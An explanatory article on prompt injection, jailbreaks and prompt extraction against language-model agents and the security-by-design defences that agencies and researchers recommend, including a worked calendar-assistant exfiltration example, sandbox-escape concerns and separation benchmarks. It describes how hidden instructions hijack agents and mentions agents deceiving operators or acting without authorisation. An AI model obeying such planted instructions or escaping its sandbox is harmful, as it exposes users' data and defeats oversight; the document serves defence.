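# Security by Design for Generative AI and Defences Against Prompt Attacks

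## Prompt attacks and the idea of security by design

A prompt attack is input text meant to make a generative AI system do something its builder or user did not intend. These systems produce text, images or computer code in response to written input, called a prompt. Many are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. The attacker may be the person typing the prompt or someone else who wrote a web page or email that the system later processes. The harm ranges from a silly reply to the theft of private files.

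Security by design means making security a requirement from the first design decision, so that it does not depend on later patches or on users being careful. Against prompt attacks, it means building the system so that an attack does little harm even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

### One stream of text

A company that offers a financial assistant, for example, usually begins with a system prompt, a passage of ordinary language that sets out the assistant's job and its limits. The company's software puts this prompt before the user's request and may then add outside material, such as documents from a search. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that system instructions, user queries, earlier dialogue, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning all reach the model as one continuous stream of tokens, the word fragments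 in which it processes text.

Developers divide the text a model reads with role tags, which label each passage as coming from the system, the user or a tool. These tags also determine priority, with a system prompt outranking a user's message. The model should treat text from a tool as information, not as instructions. It learns to follow these priorities in training, but nothing forces it to. Ye and colleagues found that models judge where a passage comes from largely by how it sounds, so they can give a web page phrased like a user's request the authority of a user. The US standards institute NIST (2025) attributes many security weaknesses in language-model applications to data and instructions sharing a channel.

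The worst immediate result of a prompt attack on a plain chatbot is bad text. An attack on an agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, can also cause harmful actions. The model still only writes text, but some of that text can be a tool call, which names a function and supplies its inputs (for example, send an email to this address with this body). The surrounding software runs the function, adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model again. It repeats these steps until the task is done.

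In this loop, outside text returned by one tool call can influence the choice of the next, so an attacker who controls that text can influence the system's actions. Every action also passes through ordinary software, which can block it.

### Who attacks whom

Prompt injection is a prompt attack in which the model follows text as an instruction when the system should treat it as data. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name on his blog on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He was responding to examples that Riley Goodside, who was experimenting with OpenAI's GPT-3 model, had posted the day before. Goodside had asked the model to translate a passage that contained a contrary instruction, and the model followed that instruction even when his prompt warned that the text might contain directions designed to trick it. Developers were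 already selling software that joined a fixed instruction to whatever a customer typed. Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the joining of strings.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and the victim is usually the builder, whose instructions the model stops following. If the system is an agent, the attack can also damage the builder's own systems. NIST gives the example of a user who manipulates the agent's tool calls to run commands on the builder's database.

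In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the system reads while working, such as a web page, email or file, without needing direct access to the system. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the concept in February 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat's browser sidebar could process the page a user had open, and instructions on that page affected the model even when they were invisible to the user. Most earlier discussion had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. In indirect attacks, the usual victims are ordinary users, because the hijacked assistant works with their data and under their name.

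A prompt attack can also harm someone other than the user, such as an employer. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's screening system will approve it. David C uses the example to show how little access an attacker needs, since the applicant submits the CV through the normal route.

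A jailbreak is a prompt attack in which the user tries to make the model break its maker's rules, such as a rule against helping with drug synthesis. The user gets what they wanted, and the harm falls on the maker and anyone the output later helps to harm. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, which is a different attack. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's definitions, in which injection targets an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model. The difference matters for defence because software that restricts an agent's tool calls can contain an injection but does nothing about a jailbreak whose harm lies entirely in the text of the answer.

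Researchers still use these terms loosely. NIST classes both jailbreaks and direct injection as "direct prompting attacks". *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" for both the direct and indirect forms. Success rates for "prompt injection" in two studies may therefore measure quite different things.

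Users can also attack a system to extract its hidden instructions. This again harms the builder, who may regard a carefully written system prompt as a trade secret. Such attacks also date from the first week the term "prompt injection" was in use, when a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to mentions of remote work and users soon got it to reveal its instructions. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60 percent of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The same techniques can extract database rows or passages from a document that the system was only supposed to summarise, in which case the victims include the people whose data the system holds. OWASP, a software security organisation, has adopted this broader view in its ranking of risks for language-model applications. According to the security company Akamai,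 the 2026 edition widens the category "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure" and keeps prompt injection in first place.

### The assistant and the calendar

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate most of the problem with an assistant that can read and write a user's email and calendar. The user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss. This takes two tool calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email the result to the boss's address.

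Now suppose outsiders can write to the calendar, as they can when an emailed invitation creates an entry. The calendar is then untrusted content, meaning any text an attacker could have written or altered. Ye and colleagues cite work in which attackers used an email invitation to locate a target, steal data and switch on a boiler.

The first example is an assistant without safeguards that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. It calls the calendar tool, which returns the day's entries. One entry is from a stranger, and its description field contains an instruction instead of meeting notes. The model receives that instruction in the same stream as the user's request and chooses its next tool call based on both. If it follows the stranger's instruction, it might send the schedule to a different address. It might also search the inbox and email what it finds to an attacker.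 Sending private data out of a system in this way is called exfiltration. The assistant can also delete appointments, because the user gave it write access. It may do any of this and still email the boss as asked, in which case the user sees a finished task and has no reason to look further.

A second assistant uses the same model but fixes its two tool calls, including the boss's address, before it opens the calendar. The surrounding software runs only those two calls, so the stranger's entry can no longer add an action or change the recipient. However, it can still change the body of the email in any way. The boss may receive an invented meeting, a schedule with an appointment missing, or a link to a fraudulent page, sent from the user's own account.

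The model is equally easy to manipulate in both assistants. The second is protected by a design-level safeguard, which ordinary software enforces outside the model even when an attacker has manipulated the model. A model-level safeguard works only if a model judges correctly. Examples include training the model to ignore commands in calendar entries, marking the entries as data, and passing them through a filter that is itself a model. A model-level safeguard might catch the invented meeting, which the fixed plan lets through, but it might also miss every attack.

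The fixed plan also prevents the assistant from doing some legitimate tasks. If the user had asked it to email whoever organised the first meeting of the day, it would have needed to get the address from the calendar. An assistant that must choose every recipient before reading the calendar could not do this.

### Older roots

The idea of protecting a system through its structure is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* for builders of shared computers, on which many people kept files that others were not supposed to see. Testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems, and in all of them users could write programs that obtained information without authorisation. No complete method existed for building a large system free of such flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles drawn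 from experience.

Several of these principles apply to the calendar assistant with little change. In a passage reprinted for a university course, *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) defines "fail-safe defaults" as granting access only where someone has permitted it, rather than wherever nobody has forbidden it. The argument for this default is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a builder forgets to put a legitimate recipient on a list of permitted addresses, an email fails and somebody complains, but if the builder forgets to put an attacker on a list of forbidden addresses, the email goes out and nobody learns of it. "Open design" holds that protection should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. This counts against any safeguard that consists of secret wording in a system prompt, since users can readily extract it.

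"Complete mediation" is harder to satisfy. It requires a check of authority on every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder add that this depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Language models have no such way. A model's request to send an email may combine instructions from the user, the developer and a stranger's calendar entry, with no record of which sources influenced it.

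In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had not caught on.

The present slogan comes from a government campaign. *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches* (2023) announced joint guidance for software manufacturers, issued on 13 April 2023 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity authorities of six other countries. An expanded edition followed in October with more partners, including agencies from Japan, South Korea, Israel and Singapore. The complaint behind the campaign was economic as much as technical, because manufacturers shipped flawed products, fixed the flaws after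 customers had installed them, and left customers to apply the patches at their own expense. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* asks manufacturers to take ownership of their customers' security, be open about weaknesses and make security a matter for top management. It argues that this kind of security needs investment at every layer of design and cannot be "bolted on" later.

The guide explicitly applies to makers of AI systems, though it allows that they may need to modify some practices. It also acknowledges that products built this way will still have vulnerabilities. CISA launched a voluntary pledge in May 2024 with 68 companies, and the total later passed 250, but the number of signatories is little evidence of how secure their products are.

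Three terms from this tradition recur throughout the debate on prompt attacks.

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a memo about an early shared operating system, credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the National Security Agency. For the schedule task, the assistant needs to read one day of the calendar and send one message to one address, so it should not have access to the inbox or permission to delete appointments.

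A trust boundary is a point in a system where material passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted component and should be checked. In the example, it lies between the calendar and the model. The prompt itself contains no such boundary, as David C points out, so the builder has to enforce one in the surrounding software. One simple rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. After reading the stranger's entry, the assistant could then do only what the stranger was already allowed to do.

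Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that an attack that gets past one can still be stopped by another. The calendar assistant might filter incoming entries, set its tool calls in advance and show the user the finished email before sending it. The layers help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. NIST warns that a detector that is also a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards, and two such layers can give little more protection than one.

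### Kinds of evidence

Tests of whether these measures work give very different results. Ye and colleagues cite research in which human attackers routinely reached success rates of 100 percent against models with near-perfect scores on standard safety tests. Much of the gap comes from how the testers chose their attacks. Some use a fixed attack set, which is written before the safeguard and not adjusted to it, while others use adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the safeguard.

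Researchers mostly report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with the safeguard in place. Neither means much alone, since an assistant that refuses to open the calendar is safe from malicious calendar entries but can't complete any task that requires reading them.

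| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Guidance from security agencies | What do experienced practitioners tell builders to do? |
| Reasoning from how models work | Why do instructions and data mix, and could a better model keep them apart? |
| Case reports and field counts | Do attacks occur in deployed systems, and what damage do they cause? |
| Experiments with fixed attacks | Does a safeguard stop attacks that are already known? |
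| Experiments with adaptive attacks, and public contests | Does it survive people who are trying to beat it? |
| Arguments from design | Which actions are out of an attacker's reach even if the model is fooled? |
| Formal proofs | Does a stated protection follow with certainty, and from which assumptions? |
| Experiments on design-level safeguards | How much protection does a working system gain, and how much utility does it lose? |
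| Makers' own reports | Which safeguards do current products contain, and what results do their makers publish? |

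## Expert guidance: what security agencies ask of builders

The secure-by-design campaign extended to AI in November 2023, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with agencies from more than a dozen other countries. The Guidelines cover design, development, deployment and operation. They list prompt injection among the attacks specific to machine learning, along with the corruption of training data. Most relevant here, they advise builders to restrict the actions of any model that can change files or send output to other systems and, where necessary, to add fail-safes outside the model. This advice outlines a design-level safeguard but leaves the choice of restrictions to the builder.

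### Advice for chatbots

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, co-signed the Guidelines and issued its own advice five months later. Its *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024) mainly covers systems that summarise documents, answer questions using a collection of documents, chat with users or write computer code. Tools appear only as "plugins" that connect the model to other business software.

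ANSSI divides attacks into manipulation of a running system through malicious queries, infection of a model during training, and exfiltration. One of its scenarios is close to indirect prompt injection. An attacker controls an outside resource that the system consults, and the model includes the attacker's material, such as a link to a malicious website, in its answer.

ANSSI recommends filtering the model's input and output as one layer of defence in depth against such attacks. It also tells organisations to list every external data source and judge how far to trust it, to limit the system's connections to what the work strictly requires, and to have a person validate interactions that are critical to the organisation. The risk analysis should start before training and consider how a malicious answer could affect users, directly or indirectly.

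ANSSI also requires the system's answers to respect each user's access rights. For example, a company's chatbot might draw on all of the company's internal documents. If the builder relies on instructing the model to keep salary records from junior staff, a prompt attack may extract those records. If the surrounding software instead retrieves only documents the user is allowed to open, the model never receives the salary records when answering junior staff, so it cannot disclose them.

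The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned advice of this kind into a list of requirements. Its technical specification TS 104 223, published in 2025, is based on a voluntary British code of practice and sets out thirteen principles covering a system from design to retirement. The most important requirement for prompt attacks is least privilege, together with a risk assessment of each permission the AI system holds on other systems. ETSI has since turned the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223. In a 2026 post that New Business reprinted, the NCSC points builders to this standard for baseline requirements and says it covers agents. A customer can write a standard into a contract and check a supplier against each provision, which is hard to do with general advice.

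### Zero trust

Older corporate networks often checked users and machines once, at the edge, and then trusted everything inside. Zero trust requires the system to verify each request when it arrives, regardless of where it comes from or whether the user, device or program has been checked before. ANSSI and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) applied this principle to systems built on language models in a joint paper in August 2025. According to the summary in ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), the agencies recommend limiting the systems' access rights, making the systems' decisions transparent and keeping critical decisions under human supervision.

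For prompt attacks, the main consequence is that the surrounding software should check the model's requests as it would check an untrusted user's, because an attacker may have written part of the model's input.

Such a check can still miss an attack because the software cannot tell whose instructions prompted a request, which is also why complete mediation is hard to satisfy. The check becomes useful against prompt injection when the permission is narrower, for example when the assistant may write only to the boss's address.

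### The 2026 guidance on agents

The most detailed official guidance so far is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand. CISA announced it on 1 May 2026. The six agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since simplifying or abolishing the process may be safer.

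The earlier texts mostly covered how to secure a system that an organisation had already decided to build, while the 2026 guidance also restricts what the organisation should use it for. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of that guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, keeps the restriction.

The agencies sort the dangers into five classes and illustrate each with a hypothetical case.

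*Privilege risks* arise when an agent has more access than its job requires. In the agencies' example, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security specialists call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. An indirect prompt injection that makes the calendar assistant search the user's inbox follows the same pattern.

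*Design and configuration risks* come from decisions made while setting the system up. A customer-support agent might check its permissions only once, when it starts, and keep relying on the result. An attacker who later compromises one of its components can use account functions that should have required a fresh check. If the company has not separated its agents properly, the attacker can also reach those that handle billing and refunds.

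Prompt injection and jailbreaks appear under *behaviour risks*, along with agents that misread a goal or deceive their operators. The example is an agent that installs software updates and can write to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall's logs in the same request. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider has no authority to order this.

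*Structural risks* come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. A tool can return instructions to the model along with its results, and one agent may accept another's false output as fact. A tool's description can also mislead, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

*Accountability risks* concern what happens after an attack. Several agents may have contributed to a harmful payment, each keeping its own partial log, and the same prompt may produce a different action when an investigator retries it. An organisation may therefore know that an attack succeeded but be unable to find the text that caused it.

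A single prompt injection can involve all five. The model's behaviour determines whether it follows the injected instructions, while privileges and configuration largely determine how much damage results.

The agencies recommend more than a hundred practices for builders and operators, grouped by stage into design, development, deployment and operation of the agent. Many are model-level safeguards, such as a clear hierarchy of instructions in the prompt, training on simulated attacks, filters that look for injected commands, and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. The agencies claim only that input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

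The agencies also recommend design-level safeguards. Each agent should have its own identity and the fewest permissions its task allows, with credentials that expire when the job ends. Software should check authorisation at every request, restrict the agent to an approved list of tools and keep it from changing its own privileges. The agencies also suggest dividing work among agents with separate roles, such as one that reads and one that acts, and isolating agents so that they cannot write to the logs. Isolating the update agent in this way would have stopped the insider in the example, however the agent interpreted the request.

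Even under these rules, a stranger's calendar entry could lead the assistant to include an invented meeting in its message. To catch such errors, the agencies ask the operator to check important parts of the output against several sources, but this is difficult when the calendar is the only record of the meeting.

The agencies also rely heavily on human approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. Designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because malicious text might manipulate an agent into skipping approval if the decision were left to the agent. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend agreement among several agents as well as human approval. NIST's warning about detectors applies here too, since the same text may deceive all the agents if they run on the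 same model.

### The software around the model

In an update on using AI to find and repair software flaws, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pays particular attention to the harness, which it defines as the layer around one or more models that handles planning, tool use, output checking and coordination between agents. The agency observes that a well-engineered harness can matter as much to a system's capability as the model inside it.

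The harness matters for protection too, because it is the part of an agent that runs the tool calls and can refuse them. The Directorate later published separate guidance, announced in *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reported that the Directorate was urging controls in the harness. The headline's claim is close to the position David C took for the UK agency in December 2025. If no available training or filter can remove the weakness, builders have to put the dependable limits in the software around the model.

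Ordinary users can rarely change an agent's harness. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals, much as it has advised organisations, to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to grant them broad access or authority. It also recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when the agent deals with outside services or other people.

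### The UK's August advice

The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had authorised. It is still preparing formal guidance, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The interim advice is mainly for organisations whose agents will have considerable autonomy, so it focuses on containing those agents.

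An organisation should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk to accept. It should then work out what could go wrong, considering the agent's instructions, its tools and every network or service it can reach, and write down what the agent must not do. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* gives the fullest account of the measures that follow.

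The NCSC treats prompts as a weak control. It recommends clear instructions about what an agent may do and when it should stop and ask. It also notes that an agent on a long task may lose important constraints when software compresses its earlier context. Builders may need to repeat those constraints, but they should not rely only on prompts or on the safeguards that come with a model. Where the consequences of failure would be too serious, they should add other safeguards, which may include classifiers or deterministic provers, programs that check an action against fixed rules.

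The firmest measures concern the sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits the files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Turner reports that the NCSC wants every agent in a sandbox, while Mascellino links the advice to higher-risk deployments. The sandbox should block network connections by default and allow only those the task requires, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to networks. If a list of permitted connections is not precise enough, a proxy (a program that relays the agent's traffic) can hold unusual communications until a person approves them.

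The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction. The lowest is unrestricted access, and the highest is no outside access, with the model running on the organisation's own machines. A similar scale for hardware runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated equipment. These scales let a builder match the protection to the risk, whereas the main advice in the joint guidance of May is to keep the risk low.

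Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, should be few and short-lived. A proxy can also add them to a request after the agent has written it, so the model never receives them. A prompt attack then cannot make the model reveal the credentials, although it may still make the agent misuse the access they provide.

The remaining measures are meant for cases where an attack succeeds. Operators should record the agent's actions and network traffic in logs that nobody can alter, and may want to confine early experiments to office hours, when staff are watching. They should also be able to stop an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model as well as ending the program.

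The NCSC accepts that an agent might find a flaw in its sandbox and escape, so it recommends several layers of isolation. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports a related doubt from Ariel Fogel, a security researcher at Pillar Security and OWASP contributor. Fogel said that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, because the attacker needed only commands already on the list. In other cases, he said, the agent's own output had changed the boundaries of its sandbox. A builder who follows the official advice could still allow both failures by approving commands too generously or letting the agent write to its own configuration.

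### OWASP's ranking

Security teams often justify work on prompt injection by noting that it ranks first in OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications. The list reflects expert judgement. For the first edition, in 2023, volunteers wrote up 43 candidate threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Prompt injection also ranked first in that edition.

A vote of this kind shows what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure how often attackers succeed, what the attacks cost, or how far the top-ranked risk exceeds the second. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the 2025 edition focuses on weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP has a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

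### What the law requires

Almost all of these measures are advice. ANSSI's text is a set of recommendations, although it often uses the word "must", and the Australian Signals Directorate states that its guidance is general and not legal advice. ETSI's standard is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it binding. Ignoring these texts does not in itself break the law, but a court or regulator might later treat them as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

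Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risk. Where appropriate, they must address inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, tampering with training data, and attacks on confidentiality.

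The article does not mention prompt injection, but a stranger's hidden instructions fit its wording well. A jailbreak fits less clearly, because the attacker is usually an authorised user. The Act also lets providers choose their safeguards, so Article 15 does not make any of the measures in the agencies' guidance compulsory.

The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that filter job applications, so the recruiter's screening tool in David C's example would normally fall under Article 15. A general calendar assistant normally would not, even though an attacker could use it to steal a lot of private data.

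As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the uses on that list from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for the products. Providers therefore can't rely on the dates in the 2024 text and need to check the Act as amended.

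### How much the agreement proves

The agencies agree on much of their advice. Since 2023 they have told builders to limit what an AI system can access, and the later texts consistently add human approval for critical actions. Both recommendations have long been used in ordinary computer security, and the reasoning behind them is that a model cannot misuse access it does not have.

The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests, because some of the same agencies worked on several of the documents and so are not independent sources. The NCSC and CISA led the work on the 2023 Guidelines and joined the May 2026 work. ANSSI signed the 2023 Guidelines, then wrote its own advice and co-wrote the zero-trust paper.

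The agencies also seldom test what they recommend. The joint guidance on agents contains no attack success rates or measurements of utility, and its cases are hypothetical. A builder who can adopt only ten of its hundred or so practices cannot tell from it which ten to choose. It recommends a filter for injected commands and a check on every request equally, although the filter is a model-level safeguard and the check can be a design-level one.

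The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that evaluation results for agents can change with small differences in wording, vary from one scenario to another and capture only part of real conditions. They say these problems can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

### Does the advice forbid useful agents?

The obvious objection to the joint guidance is that an agent confined to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is not worth much. Even the calendar assistant handles private correspondence and acts in its user's name. Taken literally, the advice rules it out, along with the agents in the agencies' own examples, which approve purchases, answer customers' account queries or maintain company computers. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the guidance arrived as businesses were racing to bring AI tools into their work. Many organisations may therefore ignore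 a rule that excludes the agents they most want.

The guidance is also not entirely consistent, because organisations that strictly followed its low-risk rule would have little need for its detailed advice on approving high-stakes actions.

The agencies answer that the restriction is a starting point. In its post on the guidance, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC acknowledges the appeal of agents and encourages "responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption". In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) likewise encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and only then extending an agent's autonomy and privileges. The joint guidance describes the same gradual approach, in which operators widen an agent's access as evaluations go well and withdraw it after failures.

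This is a reasonable answer for a company that first has an agent draft replies and later lets it send them. It is less convincing as a general rule because it widens access based on evaluations that the agencies themselves consider unreliable. A pilot may run for months without trouble only because nobody has attacked it. Builders can extend an agent's work more dependably by establishing what it could do if an attacker controlled the model completely, and granting further access only where that outcome would be tolerable.

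## Reasoning from how models work: why instructions and data mix

In a post of 8 December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, but prompt injection may never have such a fix, and developers who expect one may choose the wrong protections. Without a fix, they need to plan for an attacker who controls the model completely.

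### The database's cure

Programs use SQL, a language, to send commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website lets staff look up orders by surname, and the programmer builds each command by joining fixed SQL text to whatever someone types into the search box. The database receives a single string and only then works out its structure. An attacker who types fragments of SQL instead of a surname can change that structure, so that the command returns every customer's orders or deletes them.

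A parameterised query sends the command and the data separately. The programmer first sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database works out what the command will do. The surname arrives afterwards and can only fill the placeholder. If an attacker types a command instead of a surname, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds nobody, so the programmer doesn't need a list of dangerous inputs.

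### No placeholder in a model

A language model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this process fixes which text is instructions and which is data. A builder can put a stranger's calendar entry between markers and label it as data, but the markers are just more text that influences the prediction.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) traces the problem through the model's calculations. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The word "send" has the same embedding in a system prompt as in a calendar entry. A mechanism called attention then combines information from different positions in the text, both trusted and untrusted. When the calendar assistant chooses its next tool call, its calculation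 therefore includes a contribution from the stranger's entry, which the assistant needs in order to read the calendar.

Role tags come closest to a placeholder, because the builder's software inserts them. Many models represent a tag as a reserved token with its own embedding. An attacker can type the same characters into a web page, but server software determines whether they reach the model as the reserved token or as ordinary text. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the two encodings on four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Encoding forged tags as ordinary text lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of them. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the drop was only 8 points, because the wording still led the model to treat the forged tags as real.

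Builders can make this repair today, although its standard setting often misses the tags around tool output. The repair only stops attackers from inserting genuine tags, so an instruction in plain words still reaches the model in the same stream as everything else.

### Lessons from operating systems

Computers have a similar weakness at a lower level, because they keep program code and data in the same memory. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies more data than a program has room for, and the processor may run the excess as code. Operating systems now mark some areas of memory as non-executable, a protection called Data Execution Prevention. The processor does not run anything in those areas, whatever it contains.

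Pant and colleagues recount how attackers got around even this boundary by reusing code already in memory, and estimate that the industry needed about three decades of layered defences to contain buffer overflows. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, call the language-model version of the problem "analogous but harder". A model has no dependable equivalent of the mark a processor can check on an area of memory, so they want software outside the model to enforce the boundary.

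Pirch and colleagues compare the model to a computer user who might be tricked into anything. They compare the software around the model to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls access to files and devices and has to protect the system even when users are careless. The operating system also gives each running program its own memory, so one program cannot quietly alter another's data.

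None of the four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined had such isolation between tools. Each agent put the results of successive tool calls into one shared context, where the output of one call could influence the next. OpenClaw, the most popular of the four, was vulnerable to all 16 attacks tested, and IronClaw, whose developers made security a priority, was vulnerable to seven. Pirch and colleagues mostly used the recommended default settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts. The results therefore show which attacks can succeed against an ordinary installation, but not how often they would.

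### The inherently confusable deputy

David C prefers to think of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making the program check whose authority is behind each request. A language model cannot make that check reliably, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". The builder's aim is then to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks rather than to cure the weakness. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the task may be a bad use for a language model.

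The post groups its advice under four headings. The first is awareness. Developers need to know about the attack, and whoever is responsible for the risk needs to know that no product will remove it. Under secure design, builders should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and should limit the system's actions with ordinary software.

The third group of measures makes attacks harder, for instance by marking outside text as data. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, which attackers can reword endlessly, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. The last group monitors for attacks. Attackers usually need several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

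The design advice also includes the rule, mentioned earlier, that the assistant's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. In the calendar example, the stranger can send the user an invitation and can email the boss from their own account, but cannot read the user's calendar, search the inbox or send email in the user's name. Once the assistant has read the stranger's entry, the surrounding software should withdraw those last three abilities so that the stranger's instructions can no longer make the assistant steal anything.

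The assistant could no longer send the schedule either, because that means emailing the boss in the user's name. The builder can make an exception for one message to an address chosen before the assistant opened the calendar. This is the fixed plan described earlier, and it still lets the stranger influence the email's text.

The rule also requires the software to identify who wrote each entry. If several outsiders contributed to the day's calendar, the assistant should keep only the privileges that all of them share.

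David C sees the problem as urgent because of what happened with SQL injection. It peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building generative AI into most applications in much the same way.

### How well models separate the two

The argument so far rests on how models are built, but researchers have also measured how well they separate instructions from data. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a definition based on moving a question, called a probe, from one part of the input to the other. If *s* is the task, *d* the data and *x* the probe, the separation score of a model *g* is

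sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here *g*(*s*, *d*) is the probability distribution over the model's possible answers, D measures the difference between two such distributions, and E is the average over many examples. A model that simply joined its instructions and data would score zero, because moving the probe would change nothing.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues built a test called SEP, with 9,160 items. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" is very unlikely to appear unless the model answers the probe. The practical score is the share of probes that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, counting only those it answers when they are in its instructions.

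The table shows results for four of the nine models. The first percentage in each cell is the separation score, and the second is the share of probes the model answered when they were among its instructions.

| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt found | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 / 83.3 | 95.3 / 96.6 | not tested |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 / 86.0 | 49.8 / 74.0 | 98.4 / 51.6 |
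| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 / 84.8 | 30.8 / 86.2 | 97.0 / 69.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 / 36.7 | 92.4 / 15.3 | 95.0 / 30.1 |

Gemma-2B had the best score with a plain prompt, but it was also poor at answering probes wherever they appeared. Fine-tuning, a further round of training, raised separation above 90 percent in all seven models that received it, but usually made them less useful. GPT-4 improved on both measures with a better prompt. Zverev and colleagues treat that result cautiously because GPT-4 had helped to write the test. Even with the better prompt, GPT-4 answered hundreds of probes it should have ignored.

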